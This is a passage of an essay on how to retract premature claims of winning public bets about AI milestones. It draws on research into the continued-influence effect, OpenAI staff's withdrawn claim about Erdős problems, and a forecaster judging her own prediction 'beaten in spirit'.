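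Barnett and Besiroglu used a better format for their bet on AI milestones. They added four numbered updates above the original offer, newest first, and dated the last three. In the two newest, they concede rather than retract, but the format also suits retractions because readers learn the bet's status before its terms.

### Withdrawing a claim without losing the bet

Ben can't treat Ann's retraction as a concession. In a by-deadline bet, she can claim again if a better model passes in November. In a test-date bet such as Alexander's, withdrawing an early claim doesn't affect the result.

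Some mistakes end a bet. If Ann discovers hers in February 2028, and no other AI had passed by the deadline, she has lost and owes Ben his $500 as well as her own. If the test itself was flawed, for example because someone leaked the answers, and the terms allow no replacement, the judge may have to void the bet. Readers can't tell from "I was wrong" whether the bet is open, lost or void, so the person retracting the claim has to say which.

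If Ben paid because he believed Ann's claim, his concession should no longer count once she retracts it. She owes him the money even if she has already given it to charity. If he paid because he expected to lose anyway, as Barnett did in 2023, he might prefer to leave the money with her, so she should ask him.

### Why a correction needs to be prominent

Psychologists have found that false information often keeps influencing people after they learn it is false. They call this the continued-influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment, in which participants read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event. In Johnson and Seifert's classic version, which is about a warehouse fire, an early statement implies that someone carelessly stored flammable materials in the building, and a later one corrects this. Participants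 then answer open-ended questions that test what they remember and infer about the fire. People can keep reasoning from the careless storage even when they remember the correction.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections left a small part of a false claim's effect in place (r = −.05, p = .045). At that size, someone who has read a false claim and its correction has roughly a 53% chance of holding a more mistaken view than someone who has read neither. If the correction worked perfectly, the chance would be 50%.

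Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse when they came late or when people had already heard the claim several times. Ann should therefore correct herself quickly rather than leave it to Ben, and she should repeat the claim she is withdrawing. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports an experiment in which people relied on retracted information significantly less when they were explicitly reminded of it.

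Explaining how the mistake happened may not help in the same way. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, 65% of the people who read a plain correction to the warehouse story acknowledged it and still referred to the false information at least once. Among those who also learned that the information had been an error, 81% did. Ann should give her reason anyway, because readers need it to judge her other tests.

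These findings apply to bets only loosely. When the same researchers used a story about a van crash, the figure for a plain correction was 22% rather than 65%, so the result depends heavily on the story. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had much less influence on real-world misinformation (r = .14) than on misinformation invented for a study (r = .48). Ann's readers may therefore be harder to correct than volunteers reading about a fire. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, were still arguing with critics about how well corrections of science news work.

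A premature claim also implies that Ben was wrong about AI, and retractions may work better for the part of a claim that is about a person. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants read false, damaging information about someone and then a retraction. One found a small lasting effect on their impression of that person, and the other two found none.

Prominence also matters simply because it helps more people see the retraction. Everyone in the experiments sees the correction, but many readers of a popular post never see one. If 100,000 people see a claim and 20,000 of them see the retraction, the other 80,000 still have no reason to doubt the claim, however persuasive the retraction is.

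### OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems

In October 2025 OpenAI staff had to withdraw a claim that had reached about that many people. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a list of them online. The list had 1,103 entries at the time, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

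eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote about ten problems "listed as open" that GPT-5 had helped with. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, went further and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025), Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of such a paper. Weil's claim was therefore false, although Sellke had described the list accurately.

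Weil's post was taken down, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher whose own post had drawn 100,000 views, deleted it and said that people had misunderstood him. Marcus wrote in *Erdosgate* that he didn't know anybody who believed this explanation. The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck had known what GPT-5 actually contributed when he chose the ambiguous words "found solutions".

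Bubeck later published a long explanation. He went through one example in depth and said he had been excited about GPT-5 as a way to find and connect existing research, not about new results. This was much closer to a proper retraction, but it came days later, and he apologised for "unnecessary confusion" more than for the false impression his own words had created. A plain correction would have done OpenAI little harm, because Bloom thought the literature search was already impressive enough.

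The deletions also removed the disputed wording. Sherwood News quotes Weil's next sentence as beginning "These have", while eWeek has "They have", so readers must find a screenshot to know which is right. The difference is harmless here, but a single word can decide a bet, as "never" did for Hawking.

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, handled a similar mistake better, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On Christmas morning 2025 he posted a proof on Bloom's site that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first time a language model had resolved an open Erdős problem fully by itself. Within hours another user found that Erdős had dealt with the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake to the site's users, said it was the second time he had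 made it, and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January he and Price had an AI solution to a different problem, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

If Weil had bet in October 2025 that an AI would solve an open Erdős problem by the end of 2026, he would have had to withdraw his claim at once, but he could have made a much better one within three months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and published comments from nine mathematicians alongside the proof. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* noted that this outside validation followed earlier missteps.

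### A forecast beaten "in spirit"

Weil's claim was false on any fair reading, but an early claim can also fit what a forecaster meant without meeting the terms she wrote. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave about a 20% chance that, by the end of the year, AI would be able to write from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By the summer AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she decided that her prediction against such a paper had "clearly fallen".

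When she posted about this on X, several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. In August, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast was ambiguous but had been "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She added in a footnote that AI writes so poorly that the literal prediction might hold through the end of the year.

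That is a reasonable way to score one's own forecast. Cotra is the best authority on what she meant, and nobody loses money if she is generous. She was also ruling against herself. Under the Brier rule, a 20% forecast gets a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so someone trying to look good would have insisted on the exact words. Readers had no reason to expect strict rules, because in January, also in Planned Obsolescence, she had told them that if a task was too expensive to test, she would go by the judgement of friends who understood AI.

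The same standard becomes unfair when there is a counterparty. A commenter on the January post offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. If the two had bet on the mathematics paper, Cotra would presumably have bet that AI would write one, and saying "beaten in spirit" would have meant claiming the commenter's money. The commenter could fairly reply that the terms required a paper, and that AI's poor writing was a good reason to take the bet. Bettors who feel they have lost in spirit can choose to pay, but anyone claiming a win has to meet the terms as written.

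### Deleted posts and missing terms

Deleting a post about a bet does more damage than deleting a company's announcement, because the post may contain the bet's terms. In October 2026 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy cited screenshots of a 2022 bet with Gary Marcus whose original thread seemed to be gone. Screenshots can show what someone wrote at one point in a conversation, but they can't rule out that the parties later changed the terms or that one of them backed out. They also don't show who removed a thread or why. Threads can disappear because people close their accounts or a platform breaks its own links, so a missing thread isn't evidence of bad faith. Without the whole exchange, onlookers have no sound basis for naming a winner.

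Bettors can prevent this in a few minutes on the day they agree. They should collect the final terms on one page, as the bettors on economic growth did, because an archived copy of a long thread can easily miss replies. Either bettor can then save that page to a public archive such as the Wayback Machine, which keeps a dated copy that neither controls. One should also email the text to the other, who replies "agreed". They should repeat these steps after any amendment.

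There is still a case for deleting a false claim of victory. People may keep sharing the post without the correction, and some platforms don't let users edit old posts to add one at the top. If the post can't be edited, the claimant can quote it in full in the retraction and link to an archived copy before deleting it.

### Whether formal retractions discourage betting

Having to publish a correction after a misjudged post may deter people from betting in public. While his bet was running, Barnett worried that losing would ruin his credibility. Someone with that worry won't welcome another way to be wrong in public, and if careful forecasters stop betting, readers lose more than they gain from corrected records.

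The objection is strongest for small bets between friends. If Ann had told only Ben that she had won, a refund and a message saying "sorry, I misread the prompts" would be enough. For other bets, the burden is light. Ann's correction is about 50 words long, and a bettor who waits for the counterparty or the judge to agree before announcing a win will rarely have anything to retract.

Pressure to retract can also produce a wrong retraction. Alexander's list of mistakes at Astral Codex Ten includes an apology from June 2022 for misdescribing a politician's views. A year later, after reading the politician's book, he decided his original description had been correct and added an update withdrawing the apology. A bettor who still believes they have won shouldn't retract just to end an argument. They can mark the claim as disputed and ask the judge to rule.

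Ridicule probably deters people from retracting more than the paperwork does. In a passage reproduced on the archive page *Edwin Chen*, Alexander recalls that commenters yelled at him about his early claim and that he agreed to wait "rather than embarrass myself further". Mockery is fair when someone makes a false claim and then blames readers for misunderstanding it, but mocking a full retraction gives the next bettor a reason to delete their post and say nothing.
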